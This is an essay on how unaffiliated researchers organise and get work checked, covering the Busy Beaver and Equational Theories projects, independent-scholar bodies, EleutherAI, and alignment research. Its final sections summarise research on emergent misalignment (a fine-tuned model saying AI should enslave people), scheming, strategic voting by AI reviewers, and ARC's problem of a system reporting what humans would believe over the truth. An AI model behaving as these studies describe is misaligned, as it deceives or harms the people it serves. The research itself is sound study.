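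Contributors could use any programming language, and they shared more than 20 separate collections of code. Individuals or small groups usually developed an idea alone, then posted it for the others. Work on the machine that runs for 10⁵¹ steps before repeating passed from person to person. Pavel Kropitz and Shawn Ligocki found evidence that it never halts, using a program that skips ahead through predictable stretches. Ligocki analysed it further and announced the result in a blog post titled "Skelet #1 is infinite ... we think". Maja Kądziołka then proved the result in Coq, a proof assistant since renamed Rocq.

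### A proof by mxdys

Kądziołka and a few others had been checking parts of the work in proof assistants since 2022, but nobody had planned to check the whole project this way. Most contributors thought going through all the machines inside Coq would be too difficult and too slow. In spring 2024, a contributor known only as mxdys posted a Coq proof that went through them all. The first version left 82 machines undecided and the second left one. The third proved that *S*(5) = 47,176,870.

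The last machine to be settled was number 17 on Georgiev's list. A contributor called savask had worked out what it does, and Chris Xu had written a proof that it never halts. mxdys found a different proof, which takes up nearly 7,000 lines of Coq.

The proof made the database and the rule about reproducing programs obsolete, since Coq now listed the machines and verified the deciders itself. But bbchallenge's announcement, *BB(5) = 47,176,870* (2024), says that mxdys's proof used or improved on work by more than ten other people, and names who contributed each method and each difficult machine. Most of the ingenuity went into a small share of the machines. Simple checks for halting and looping settled about 97% of them, by Stérin's figures in *Coq proof of the fifth Busy Beaver value*.

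People could accept the result without knowing who mxdys was. The theorem and the definitions it depends on are in a separate file of 121 lines, which Blanchard and colleagues say a reader can follow without knowing Coq. Anyone can run the proof on a laptop. The run took about 13 hours at first and now takes 45 minutes on a machine with 13 processor cores.

Two Coq experts with academic posts, Yannick Forster and Théo Zimmermann, also examined the proof. According to the review page for mxdys's *Coq-BB5* (2024), they agreed that the formal statement means what the project said it meant and that the proof relies on only one standard extra assumption. They also looked for signs that it exploited a bug in Coq. The page describes its review system as "extremely minimal", but two people could do the review because they did not have to check 181 million machines themselves.

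The pseudonymous maintainer of xz Utils won people's trust through more than two years of useful patches, then betrayed it. A mathematical proof that passes these checks is correct whatever its author intended. Blanchard and colleagues think welcoming anonymous contributors also helped people feel at ease. They list mxdys, savask and another pseudonymous contributor, Iijil, as co-authors of the paper, which Stérin presented in June 2026 at STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science. To use such credit to get a job, a contributor would still have to reveal their real name.

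### Disorder and research maintainers

Most contributors had no academic affiliation. They were mainly students or people with software-related jobs, and the majority seem to have been under 30. Most of them never met in person.

They talked mainly on Discord, an instant-messaging service. By the time of the 2025 paper, the project's server had about 1,300 members, about 100 of them active in a given month. About 400 people had posted some 135,000 messages. A much smaller group, 19 people according to bbchallenge's slides *BB(5) in 5 minutes*, did the work that ended up in the proof. The slides also describe the project as having "no management" and doing "entropically-driven research".

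This suited people who were already following the conversation. Because everything happened in public, motivated newcomers could build on existing results and find something to work on. But many newcomers said they felt overwhelmed by the disorder. Polymath's latecomers had to read hundreds of numbered comments in order, whereas here the relevant messages could be anywhere in a round-the-clock chat.

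The project relied on "research maintainers" to keep track of what people had found. Blanchard and colleagues compare them to the maintainers of open-source software, and the 2024 announcement names five. In August 2025 Ligocki, one of the five, started a monthly digest drawn mainly from the Discord server and invited others to add to it (Ligocki 2025, *TMBR*). The group also tried devoting a month to a single problem. According to *TYBR*, BusyBeaverWiki's review of 2025, this led people to clarify and verify results scattered across the server and the wiki.

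A proper archive would also help newcomers and protect the record if somebody deleted their messages. The August 2026 issue of BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* reports that members had earlier rejected a public archive of the whole server because it would have changed how they talked to one another. In September a member began an archive that includes only messages from people who opt in. Gowers had wanted people to post half-formed ideas, and they may do so more readily when they don't expect strangers to find those ideas years later.

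### Twenty-two million implications

The Equational Theories Project began in September 2024, when Terence Tao proposed it as an experiment in organising this kind of work. It used the proof assistant Lean from the start.

The subject is rules for combining two things into one, such as addition and subtraction. A law is an equation written with ⋄, which stands for any such rule, and a rule satisfies the law if the equation holds whatever values are put into it. Addition satisfies the commutative law, *x* ⋄ *y* = *y* ⋄ *x*, but subtraction does not. One law implies another if every rule that satisfies the first also satisfies the second.

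The law *x* ⋄ *x* = *y* ⋄ *z* implies the commutative law, because *y* ⋄ *z* and *z* ⋄ *y* must both equal *x* ⋄ *x*.

The commutative law does not imply the associative law, (*x* ⋄ *y*) ⋄ *z* = *x* ⋄ (*y* ⋄ *z*), as the game of rock, paper, scissors shows. Let *x* ⋄ *y* be whichever wins, or *x* if they are the same. Order doesn't affect which wins, so the operation is commutative. But (rock ⋄ paper) ⋄ scissors is paper ⋄ scissors, which is scissors, while rock ⋄ (paper ⋄ scissors) is rock ⋄ scissors, which is rock.

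The project set out to determine, for the 4,694 simplest laws, those that use the operation at most four times, whether each one implies each of the others. That makes 4,694 × 4,693 = 22,028,942 questions. One person working full-time and spending a minute on each answer would need more than 180 years to check them all.

Participants needed only 10,657 direct proofs to establish all of the roughly eight million true implications. They derived the rest using shortcuts, such as the fact that if law A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C. To find counterexamples, participants had a computer try every possible rule on sets of up to four objects, and 524 of these rules were enough to disprove more than 13 million implications.

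That left more than 200,000 false implications, which needed other methods. Most of these were also quick to settle, but perhaps two dozen required delicate constructions of their own. The hardest took several people several months and more than 4,000 lines of Lean. The participants finished on 14 April 2025. They also considered the same questions for rules on finite sets only, and settled all but one and its mirror image.

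### From a task to an accepted proof

In an earlier project to write a known proof in Lean, Tao had posted lists of tasks in a chat forum and recorded by hand who had claimed which. This took a lot of time. Bolan, Breitner and colleagues (2025), in *The Equational Theories Project*, describe how they automated much of it on GitHub:

1. An organiser posts a task, sometimes because a contributor has suggested it in the project's chat.
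2. A contributor claims the task by commenting on it, and software prevents anyone else from claiming it at the same time.
3. The contributor works on it and submits the result as a pull request.
4. Software runs Lean and additional checking programs on the submission, and reviewers look at it.
5. If everything is in order, a maintainer merges it into the project.

Contributors claimed tasks and could give them up, so nobody had to worry that someone else was about to finish the same proof. The team organising a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has since adopted the system.

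Some people could contribute without knowing Lean by using the Finite Magma Explorer, a web page where they could type in a table for a rule and see which of the 4,694 laws it satisfied. If the table settled an open question, the page showed this and gave instructions for submitting it. An amateur could therefore find out within seconds whether an idea was correct and new, whereas Marjorie Rice had needed Martin Gardner and Doris Schattschneider to tell her this about her pentagons.

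At least five of the 34 authors described themselves as unaffiliated, though one of them was Nicholas Carlini, a well-known researcher in machine-learning security. Bolan and colleagues also report contributions from people with no graduate training in mathematics.

Many of the proofs that people first wrote in ordinary language contained serious errors. One participant, Petracci, describes in a master's thesis how writing a proof in Lean exposed mistakes in the informal version. Lean is useful to someone with no colleagues because it rejects a faulty step at once and checks as many corrections as the author submits. It is less useful to an author who cannot see how to fix the step. In this project, maintainers and other contributors helped people who got stuck.

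### What a proof assistant certifies

Lean lets people write proofs in a fairly convenient language and translates them into very small logical steps. A part of the program called the kernel then checks each step. Since the kernel is small and many people have tested it, users have to trust much less code than they would in an ordinary program of the same length. Bugs that would let the kernel accept a false statement are rare but do occur. The Equational Theories Project guarded against them with a separately written checker, and also banned shortcuts that bypass the kernel.

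The kernel checks that a proof proves a particular formal statement, but not that the statement is the one people intended. If the 121-line file had mistakenly allowed Turing machines to move only to the right, Coq would have accepted a correct proof about those much simpler machines. That is why Forster and Zimmermann read the definitions, and why Bolan and colleagues make maintainers responsible for reviewing them. This difficulty arose hundreds of times on the Erdős site because each problem there needs its own formal statement, whereas the Equational Theories Project could use the same few definitions for 22 million questions.

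Some of the work also happened outside the proof assistant. Lean checked the direct proofs and counterexamples in the Equational Theories Project, but ordinary programs combined them into answers to all 22 million questions. The Busy Beaver group also used Coq's list of machines to calculate the most 1s that a halting five-state machine can leave on its tape (4,098). Coq did not check that calculation, so the group went back to its old method and had three people reproduce it independently.

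A proof assistant can't help decide whether a question is worth asking. Lean would have checked the 22 million implications in the Equational Theories Project the same way if they had been pointless. Tao chose the project's subject, prompted by a question on a mathematics website, because it was of some research interest and suited a large group of contributors.

It also doesn't explain why a result is true. The Busy Beaver group had a complete proof by mid-2024, then spent more than a year writing a paper that people could read. *Language models resolving OEIS conjectures* (Tom, 2026) describes a similar difficulty with computer-checked proofs that AI found for conjectures in an online encyclopedia of number sequences. The encyclopedia's editors found the proofs hard to cite precisely while only the Lean files and short sketches were available.

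Maintainers of the Equational Theories Project still had to welcome newcomers, create tasks, repair the automation and review code. Tao also kept a log, which he updated daily during the busiest period. Bolan and colleagues compare the maintainers' role to that of the lead scientist and senior researchers in a large experiment, and they regret not having more maintainers at the start. Contributors spent time developing theory that Lean's standard library already contained, and by the time they noticed, replacing their version was not worth the effort.

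### AI tools since 2024

Language models played little part in either original project. mxdys did not use AI code completion for the Coq proof. In the Equational Theories Project, models helped write the web pages and some routine code, and ChatGPT once suggested a set of rules that settled every question about one law. Models did not help with most of the hard questions. Older programs that search systematically for proofs were far more useful.

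By 2026 one person with a model could do work that had previously taken a group. In July Marcelo Fornet used Anthropic's Claude to translate the Busy Beaver proof from Coq into Lean, according to BusyBeaverWiki. The translation lacked only two machines on 14 July and was complete by 25 July. Translating a proof is much easier than finding one, but it still has some value as a check, because a bug in Coq is unlikely to appear in Lean too. In August a contributor called carrino used Claude to finish a Coq proof of a new result, the four-state value of the Beeping Busy Beaver variant.

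Automatic solvers now compete on questions like those in the Equational Theories Project. *Rózsa* (Kissas, 2026) describes a program that answered 199 out of 200, each with a proof or counterexample checked by Lean, but placed sixth. The program relies on systematic search, and using a language model is optional. It had limited success with counterexamples that require an infinite set, which were also among the hardest for people.

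The Busy Beaver group has moved on to six-state machines. At the end of July 2026 it had 1,064 machines left to settle, counting equivalent machines as one. It settled 65 in August and 202 in September, and BusyBeaverWiki attributes much of the increase to AI. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* lists 608 machines remaining on 30 October.

On the Erdős site, AI produced proofs faster than people could assess them. The Busy Beaver group has coped better so far, probably because everyone is answering the same kind of question. Once Coq accepts a proof that a listed machine never halts, nobody has to check whether the result is new or answers the intended question.

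Proofs in ordinary language still have to wait for a person to check them. Three such proofs, for machines with three states and three symbols, waited more than 200 days before mxdys wrote the last ones in Coq in March 2026, according to BusyBeaverWiki. In August mxdys used a language model to produce proofs for 20 six-state machines, but at first could confirm only two of them. But AI may be shortening the wait. On 4 September the user fifi_49513 posted a claim about another machine, and mxdys confirmed it in Coq the next day.

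### Problems that suit this kind of work

Both projects had an exact question that people could state in a formal language before they knew the answer. Both questions split into a huge number of smaller ones that people could work on separately. Bolan and colleagues stress how much these varied in difficulty. A beginner could settle some easy cases and reduce the number left unsolved, and a method that failed on the hardest cases might still work on thousands of others. Many research problems have no easy cases, and an incomplete attempt at one may be useless.

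Good organisation cannot make every such question answerable. One of the six-state machines, called Antihydra, in effect starts with the number 8 and keeps multiplying by one and a half, rounding down, which gives 12, 18, 27, 40 and so on. It halts only if the odd numbers ever outnumber the even ones by more than two to one. That is extremely unlikely, but as of October 2026 nobody had proved that it never happens, and nobody can establish *S*(6) until somebody settles the question. Blanchard and colleagues predict that nobody will ever establish *S*(6), though they note that Brady made the same prediction about *S*(5) in 1990.

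## Organisations set up by and for unaffiliated researchers

The Busy Beaver contributors came together around one question, and a chat server gave them most of the organisation they needed. Unaffiliated researchers in general have no common question, so a historian and a biologist who have both left their universities may have little to say about each other's drafts. But both need something to write in the affiliation box when they submit a paper, and both may miss having colleagues. Several standing organisations offer an affiliation and colleagues to independent researchers in any field. Two groups in machine learning act more like shared laboratories.

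### The National Coalition of Independent Scholars

After American higher education expanded rapidly and then contracted, many people with new doctorates could not find academic jobs. Some of them formed local societies, beginning with the Institute for Research in History in New York in 1976. The National Coalition of Independent Scholars (NCIS) was founded in 1989. According to NCIS, the local groups wanted a central body that could deal with foundations, professional societies and the federal government.

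Applicants to NCIS must show they are already doing research. According to its *Membership Levels & Qualifications*, full members normally need peer-reviewed publications and a graduate degree. Associate members can offer work in progress, and the membership committee may ask them for article drafts, transcripts or dissertation chapters. People with tenure or a secure academic contract cannot join. NCIS normally decides within two weeks and refunds the dues of anyone it turns down.

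Because of this vetting, an editor who knows NCIS can infer from its name on a submission that somebody has looked at the author's record, though not at the paper itself. The name is no help to an editor who has never heard of NCIS.

NCIS is small. Its *About* page lists more than 250 scholars in 26 countries, but this may be out of date, since the American Historical Association's directory entry, *National Coalition of Independent Scholars*, already listed 250 in December 2023. Full members pay $60 a year and associates pay $50, so 250 people would pay at most $15,000 a year in total, which is what MATS pays one fellow for twelve weeks. NCIS's grants are correspondingly small, at up to $150 for research expenses and up to $599 for attending a conference.

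Members can review each other's drafts of articles, book chapters or grant proposals without charge, according to NCIS's *Membership Benefits*. How well this works must depend a good deal on the subject. A historian of religion will probably find a competent reviewer among 250 people from every discipline, while a number theorist may find only general readers, who can help improve the introduction but are unlikely to spot a mistake in the proof.

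NCIS also publishes a free-to-read journal, *The Independent Scholar*, which accepts submissions from members of NCIS and its partner groups. Its peer review is double-blind, so authors and reviewers do not know one another's names. Recent volumes contain three or four new essays each, mostly in the humanities, so only about one member in sixty can appear in any volume. NCIS's *TIS Recent Issues* also lists several authors more than once. Jordan Lavender, who writes on subjects including Spanish forms of address and Jewish history, has essays in four of the first ten volumes.

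Meetings have become rarer, or at least moved online. NCIS last held its own in-person conference in June 2019, in Massachusetts, and co-hosted another in Manchester in 2023. NCIS's *Conferences* announces the next conference for April 2027, with partner groups running local sessions in different time zones. NCIS was taking proposals for it until 31 October 2026, so the organisation is still active.

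### How the Ronin Institute closed and started again

The biologist Jon Wilkins founded the Ronin Institute in New Jersey in 2012. It could receive and administer research grants for its scholars, a service that NCIS members generally lacked. Ronin scholars could therefore get past the kind of rule that still excludes independent researchers from the Mercor fund for AI safety.

Tax filings in ProPublica's *Ronin Institute For Independent Scholarship Incorporated* show that the institute's revenue rose from $16,147 in the 2013 financial year to $1.26 million in 2021. Much of that was probably grant money for particular projects. The institute also filed a 2022 audit of the kind required when a US nonprofit spends at least $750,000 of federal grants in a year. Revenue then fell to $783,575 in 2023 and about $300,000 in 2024.

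The Ronin Institute dissolved in September 2024. In a progress update to former members, Saydjari (2025) writes that three board members had decided to resign and close it. Its scholars lost their email accounts, their shared chat and the right to put its name on new papers. The institute had a board, a payroll and a legal identity, but it still depended on a few people, much as the Royal Society's journal had depended on Henry Oldenburg and faltered when he died.

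Some former members spent months drafting new bylaws. In April 2025 they incorporated a successor in California, the Ronin Institute for Independent Scholarship 2.0 (RIIS 2.0). They had no outside funding. Volunteers lent money for filing fees and insurance, and held meetings on a Zoom account that one of them still had from a job at the University of Colorado.

RIIS 2.0 now charges $100 a year and has no paid staff. Its fellows have elected a council, which was due to replace the interim one on 27 October 2026. The organisation's FAQ gives no membership total.

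RIIS 2.0 is easier to join than NCIS. Applicants need the equivalent of one year at university and a sincere intention to do scholarly work, at whatever intensity suits them. They must also attend an event before applying, and at least two fellows read each application. Fellows get a vote, an email address, a directory entry, and access to a Discord server and mostly online events.

RIIS 2.0 does not provide its researchers with a reviewer, and it warns that its name under a paper does not mean that anyone there has read or approved the work. It also cannot provide library access, a laboratory or an ethics board, and it does not currently administer grants as a routine service. The successor therefore has the old institute's name and company without the service that made the institute unusual.

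The requirement to attend an event may also help screen out fake applicants. Paola Di Maio runs a separate group that also uses the Ronin name. In *Welcome New Ronin Scholars*, Di Maio (2026) reports having rejected some requests that seemed inauthentic, but did not know how to tell real applicants from bots. Di Maio was considering video calls, but doubted that even those were still foolproof.

### IGDORE's uncertain state

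The Institute for Globally Distributed Open Research and Education (IGDORE), based in Sweden, has paid more attention than the others to how its affiliates do their research. It expects them to follow a code of research conduct and encourages them to share data and materials so that other people can verify their results. Sharing removes one obstacle to criticism, but someone still has to care enough about a result to rerun the analysis.

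COKI's *Institute for Globally Distributed Open Research and Education*, a page of publication statistics, records 266 publications from the institute (IGDORE) up to 2024, 86% of them free to read. In September 2025, Di Maio told other independent scholars in *And what is happening at IGDORE?* that the founder had left the board earlier that year, and passed on news that a researcher who had been acting as director had also left. It is unclear whether IGDORE still operates in 2026 and, if so, how it is funded.

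### EleutherAI and the cost of computing

EleutherAI began in July 2020, when Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao started a Discord server for people who wanted to build an open equivalent of GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had described but not released. Members write in *EleutherAI* (2022) that they did their research entirely in public, so that anyone could watch and contribute at every stage.

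A newcomer therefore did not have to apply. She could join the server, read the discussion of a project and offer to do part of the work. Her critics were mainly the other people on the project, who had a reason to check what she did. If she added a badly cleaned set of documents to the training data, everybody's model would be worse. Maintainers of open-source software read strangers' patches for much the same reason.

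Some of the work was easy to divide among people. The group's first big publication was the Pile, a collection of more than 800 gigabytes of text from 22 sources, and different people could prepare different sources. People could also write separate tests for the group's evaluation software, which became a standard tool for measuring language models.

Training a model did not divide in this way. A common estimate of the number of arithmetic operations needed is

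*C* ≈ 6*ND*,

where *N* is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model, and *D* is the number of tokens, or word fragments, that it is trained on. The 6 comes from about two operations per parameter to process each token and another four to work out how to adjust the parameters. GPT-J, which EleutherAI released in June 2021, had about 6 billion parameters and trained on about 400 billion tokens, so it took roughly 1.5 × 10²² operations. A good gaming graphics card of the time, managing perhaps 30 trillion operations a second, would have needed about 15 years.

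Hundreds of volunteers with such cards could not have shared the job, because the processors have to exchange large amounts of data after every small step and home internet connections were far too slow. EleutherAI needed someone to donate a single large cluster. Google provided its own AI chips free through a programme for researchers. CoreWeave, a company that rents out graphics processors, supplied the hardware for a model with 20 billion parameters, released in February 2022. It was then the largest model of its type that anyone could download. CoreWeave stood to gain customers if people wanted to run such models.

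EleutherAI depended on donors of computing power differently from how Ramanujan depended on Hardy. Such donors do not need to understand the research, but they can decide whether it happens. EleutherAI could attract them because it had already published useful work and because few other groups were trying to build open models. A lone researcher with a good idea for an equally large experiment would have had neither advantage.

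### What changed when EleutherAI hired people

In early 2023 the volunteers' group became a non-profit institute with paid researchers, backed by companies including Stability AI and Hugging Face. Other organisations had begun to release their own large models, so the group shifted its focus from training ever larger ones to studying how models work and how to align them.

Its best-known publication from that year, Pythia, fits this change. The team trained models of eight sizes on the same text in the same order and saved 154 snapshots of each during training. Other researchers could compare the snapshots to see when a model learned something, without training the models themselves. This was useful to independent researchers outside EleutherAI, because examining a small trained model takes far less computing power than training one.

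Paid staff can keep up work that volunteers tend to drop when they get busy, such as maintaining software that thousands of people use, but an organisation has to fund their salaries every year. Holdings' *Eleutherai Institute*, an entry in a directory of nonprofits, lists the institute's annual revenue as $2.8 million without giving the year. That is nearly 190 times what NCIS could collect in dues from 250 members.

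Raising that sort of money has brought new questions from donors. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025), Stella Biderman, who leads the institute, has got used to being asked, "How do we know you won't pull an OpenAI?" OpenAI also began as a non-profit and then built a very large business.

EleutherAI is the clearest success among these organisations, but it does not fit well as an example of a lasting alternative to employment. It solved its money problem largely by becoming an employer, so the volunteers it hired were no longer unaffiliated. The rest still had to earn a living elsewhere.

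### ML Collective as a laboratory without a building

Rosanne Liu and Jason Yosinski, who had both worked at Uber's AI laboratory, founded ML Collective to give other people the kind of group they had there. *The ML Collective Open Collaboration Social @ ICLR 2024* (Liu, Entezari and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a place for "anyone in need of a research lab", including retired people, people who have not yet gone to college, and researchers whose laboratory gives them little support.

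EleutherAI's members criticised one another's work because they were building something together, whereas ML Collective treats criticism and training as its purpose. In *Open Collaboration in ML Research*, Ng, Gu and colleagues argue that beginners need more than free lectures, papers and code. They also have to practise coding, plotting, debugging and writing alongside mentors or peers. Somebody looking at a beginner's graph may see at once why her experiment failed, which she could read a hundred good papers without learning.

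Joining ML Collective is free. By 2024 its Discord server had more than 6,000 members and its email list more than 3,000. Members could come to a weekly reading group, then seven years old, or meet to work on projects, review one another's papers and present results. The reading group still had outside speakers in August 2025, according to the organisation's posts, but it is not clear how active the organisation has been in 2026.

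Volunteers do all the work at ML Collective, according to its home page, so the feedback members can get is limited by the hours experienced researchers give. If 60 of them each gave two hours a week, that would come to just over a minute for each of 6,000 members. Most members of a large Discord server are inactive, though. If the active share were the same as on the Busy Beaver server, about one in thirteen, each active member would get about 16 minutes a week, which is enough for a useful comment on a graph but not for a careful reading of a paper.

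These figures for hours are invented, but the senior people certainly have other jobs. ICLR noted in 2024 that Liu was also a manager at Google DeepMind. The company was in effect paying the salary of someone who helped to run a laboratory for unaffiliated researchers.

### Testimony, counts and a possible test

These organisations offer mainly testimony as evidence that their members publish more or get better criticism. The *NCIS Guide for Independent Scholars* (Haste and Baines, 2024) collects personal accounts from people who found independent research difficult but satisfying. One contributor, Kathryn Burrows, teaches, consults and writes much as an academic would, but at her own pace. Such accounts show what membership can be like for people who value it, but members who left after a year because they found no useful reader are unlikely to have contributed.

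Publication counts do not show whether membership helps researchers either. Some of the 266 papers from IGDORE might have been published anyway, under another affiliation or none, and researchers can belong to such bodies while holding a university post. NCIS requires most full members to have published before they join, so if they published more than other independent scholars, the entry requirement could explain the difference.

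The Ronin Institute's closure would allow a better test, because all its scholars lost the same affiliation at once, whatever the quality of their work. A researcher could compare their output before and after September 2024 with that of NCIS members over the same years, much as economists did with scientists whom the First World War cut off from foreign research. The comparison would not measure the quality of the criticism they received, and scholars who had a second affiliation would make any effect harder to detect.

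### An alternative to an academic post?

Supporters see these organisations as a permanent home for scholars whom universities overlook. The founders of RIIS 2.0 reject the idea that a tenure-track job is the only legitimate path and want to make room for people who do research part-time or in bursts. Haste and Baines report that NCIS receives a growing number of applications, including some from tenured academics who are giving up their jobs for a better work-life balance.

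Company is also valuable in itself. Independent Scholars, an online group for the humanities, gives people a place to say hello in the morning and chat, and a routine to keep them working. This costs almost nothing to provide, and it addresses the loneliness that the MATS alumnus complained of, even if nobody there can judge a member's argument.

Critics reply that such bodies do little to relieve the main shortages, which are of money, library access and senior readers. The organisations' own descriptions support much of this. NCIS calls access to research materials a perennial issue and can offer only a discount on one large journal archive, while RIIS 2.0 cannot afford a library subscription. The NCIS guide has chapters on paying the bills and on not getting grants, and its editors write that independent scholars often rely on side jobs.

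Both sides can be right about different people. A retired professor with a pension may need only an email address, some company and a conference to speak at, and $60 or $100 a year is a good price for these. A 28-year-old with rent to pay and an unfinished theory needs an income and a reader who knows the subject well enough to find flaws in the theory. NCIS's exchange of drafts might provide that reader if one of its roughly 250 members happens to work on the same topic.

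## Which mechanisms fit which kinds of alignment research

People who work on alignment disagree about whether newcomers should do research without a supervisor. In early 2023, when many newcomers were living on individual grants, sceptics argued that no other field leaves junior people to work alone without structure. They doubted that such people would learn enough to lead other people's research. They also warned that two years of independent work that produced little looks worse to an employer than a mediocre doctorate.

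Others replied that Albert Einstein had no supervisor at the patent office in Bern in 1905, when he published the special theory of relativity. They added that independent work is probably easier before a field has settled its methods. They expected most of it to come to nothing, but thought a few people might lay foundations that everybody else could use.

### Unsupervised beginners and Einstein

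The sceptics' claim is too strong as history. Marjorie Rice had no supervisor, and neither did most contributors to the Busy Beaver Challenge or the many programmers who have sent a first patch to an open-source project. But they all had some way to find out whether their work was right. Doris Schattschneider checked Rice's work, the programmers relied on maintainers and automatic tests, and the Busy Beaver group used Coq. The history better supports the narrower claim that beginners have rarely done well without such checks.

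Einstein is a poor counterexample to that version. He had a physics degree from the Zurich Polytechnic and had already published five papers in *Annalen der Physik*, and the University of Zurich accepted his doctoral thesis in 1905. He discussed his ideas with his friend Michele Besso, whom he thanked in the relativity paper. Max Planck, who advised the journal on theoretical physics, took up relativity within months. Physics also had settled methods by then. Readers could follow Einstein's derivations from known laws, and within a few years Jean Perrin's experiments had confirmed his predictions about how tiny particles move in a liquid.

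Unsettled methods both help and hinder outsiders. Where no standard training exists, an outsider has less to catch up on, and a professor may have no better approach to offer. But readers also have no agreed way to tell a promising idea from a bad one, so they have more reason to rely on the author's reputation, which makes it hard for an outsider to get a hearing.

Funders, as well as supervisors, can tell beginners what they are missing. One researcher took up alignment as a hobby in 2019 while working full-time, hoping at first only to write useful comments on other people's posts. The researcher's first original ideas turned out to be bad. After blogging about better ones for about a year, the researcher applied to the Long-Term Future Fund, which rejected the application but explained exactly what it lacked. Another funder offered a grant a few months later. It is unknown how many people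 gave up after a similar rejection.

### Three kinds of work compared

No single mechanism fits all alignment research, because theorems, experiments and arguments differ in the four properties that determine how an outsider can get work examined.

| | Formal theory | Experiments on models | Conceptual work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of checking | Low for a computer-checked proof, high for its definitions | Low for rerunning code, higher for interpreting the result | High |
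| Divisibility | Good once the definitions are fixed | Good | Poor |
| Willing reviewers | Few, but some are outside the field | More, especially for popular tools | Few, and mostly busy |
| Harm from openness | Usually low | Sometimes high | Usually low |

These are rough judgements, and a single paper may belong in more than one column.

### Theorems and their definitions

*Delegating Authorization to Misaligned Agents* is one of four papers that the Alignment Journal, a new publication for foundational research, listed as under review in late 2026. It is about when a panel of AI reviewers can safely approve another AI agent's actions, even if none of the reviewers shares the user's aims.

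Suppose a user wants a journey to be both cheap and short. One reviewer scores plans only by price and another only by time. Neither reviewer is aligned with the user, but if both prefer a new plan to the existing one, the user should too.

More generally, let *uᵢ* be the change in reviewer *i*'s score compared with a baseline plan, and *U* the change in the user's. The panel may approve a plan despite *k* objections if, whichever *k* reviewers one leaves out, the rest satisfy

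*U* = *w*₁*u*₁ + *w*₂*u*₂ + … + *r*,

where no weight *wᵢ* is negative and *r* is never negative for any plan the agent could propose. To see why, leave out the *k* reviewers who objected. Everyone remaining approved, so none of their scores fell, and *U* cannot be negative either. The paper also shows that no weaker condition would give the same guarantee, which takes more work to prove.

A proof assistant could check both directions, but not whether real AI reviewers have stable scores of this kind or report them honestly. The paper partly addresses honest reporting, and finds that strategic voting can make the more permissive rules unsafe even when each reviewer is aligned. Someone who knows both the mathematics and how AI systems behave still has to judge whether the definitions describe anything worth guaranteeing.

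This kind of work is therefore best done with a proof assistant for the steps and a professional partner for the definitions. The partner should come first, because a wrong definition makes all the later proofs useless. Once the definitions are settled, an organiser can post separate lemmas as tasks, as the Equational Theories Project did. Reviewers are also easier to find than for an argument about the distant future, because mathematicians outside alignment can check the proofs.

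### Experiments that a stranger can repeat

In February 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of an assistant giving users insecure code without warning them. The resulting model also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, including that AI should enslave people. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. By June another group had produced it in models anyone can download, including one with only half a billion parameters.

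Code review suits this sort of work. A reader can examine the training script line by line, run it and check whether it produces similar answers. A second person should also write the program again from the description, as in the Busy Beaver group. People can divide the work by testing different models or training data.

Deciding what a successful replication means takes longer. The malicious answers might reflect a broad change in the model or a narrower pattern that the chosen questions happened to trigger. Transformer describes a 2025 paper that compared studies of scheming (AI systems covertly pursuing aims their developers did not intend) with ape-language research from fifty years earlier. The paper warned that a small, closely connected group of authors may read too much into alarming behaviour. An outsider with no stake in the conclusion could be a useful critic, but only after learning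 enough to design a fair test.

Replications currently earn little formal credit. MacKinlay and Riedel (2026), the managing editors of the Alignment Journal, wrote in *An alignment journal coming soon* that they wanted to start with a narrow theoretical scope and had no plans to accept replications of empirical work. One member of the team also thought replication mattered less in machine learning than in the physical sciences. That view underrates how replication could help newcomers, who can show that they can run an experiment properly by repeating a known result, much as a programmer can show competence by fixing a bug.

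### Arguments that need expert objections

Another paper on the journal's list, *Superalignment Anti-Literature Review*, reviews 23 proposals for controlling superintelligent AI, from shutdown buttons to debate between AI systems, focusing on their limitations. It concludes that several look promising but may make the AI less capable. Tests on existing models can't settle most of this. A critic has to know each proposal well enough to judge whether the objection is fair and whether the proposal's supporters have answered it.

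The procedure Mersenne organised for Descartes's *Meditations* suits this kind of work best. An author would send a draft to several people who disagree with it for different reasons, then publish their objections with the author's replies.

Employees of the leading AI companies can already get comments on their drafts from well-informed people. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, explains why he still worries about future models even though current ones behave well. He adapted the essay from an internal document and thanked 19 named people for discussion and comments. LessWrong readers added about 100 comments. An unknown author might get some public comments too, but would find it much harder to get 19 well-informed people to respond to a draft.

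Agreeing in advance on what would count as a refutation can reduce the effort. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit founded by Paul Christiano, has rejected a proposed alignment method whenever it could tell a plausible story about how the method would eventually fail. This test let its researchers rule out most ideas on paper. ARC acknowledges that the test may also lead them to dismiss methods that would work on realistic models, but it gives an outsider a definite answer. The test is closer to Landau's form for Fermat proofs than ordinary essay criticism is.

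### Two contests with different tasks

The AI Alignment Prize ran for four rounds from 2017 to 2018 and was open to any kind of alignment work. Christiano funded it, and the LessWrong writers Zvi Mowshowitz and Vladimir Slepnev organised it. Entries fell from about 40 in the first round to 10 in the last, and the organisers then ended the prize.

In the discussion afterwards, a participant counted 16 awards and thought all the winners either worked on alignment full-time or had enough financial support to concentrate on it. One winner disagreed because they had developed an idea during walks and dull classes while studying and doing unrelated research. Another, Vanessa Kosoy, said she would probably have written her essay much later or not at all without the prize. She usually published only work with substantial theorems, and the contest gave her a reason to write down a research plan. She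 is now a senior editor of the Alignment Journal.

Several people said they had stopped entering because the winning work was so polished. Slepnev concluded that beginners needed gradual rewards more than a high-stakes competition. Others thought the prize had ended too soon, because people will not spend six months on an idea unless they expect a prize to exist when they finish. Both explanations fit the fall in entries, and four rounds are too few to distinguish between them.

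ARC's contest on Eliciting Latent Knowledge, held in early 2022, set one problem instead. In this problem, an AI system guards a diamond and predicts what its cameras will show. A thief might put a picture of the diamond in front of a camera. The system's internal predictions might reflect this, and ARC wanted a way to train the system to report the theft.

Suppose somebody proposes training the system on cases where people already know the right answer. A system that reports the truth would do well in these cases, but so would one that gives whatever answer a person watching the screen would believe. The training cannot favour the first over the second because they differ only when the cameras mislead people, which is when the answer matters most. Anyone making a proposal therefore had to explain why the training would not produce the second kind of system.

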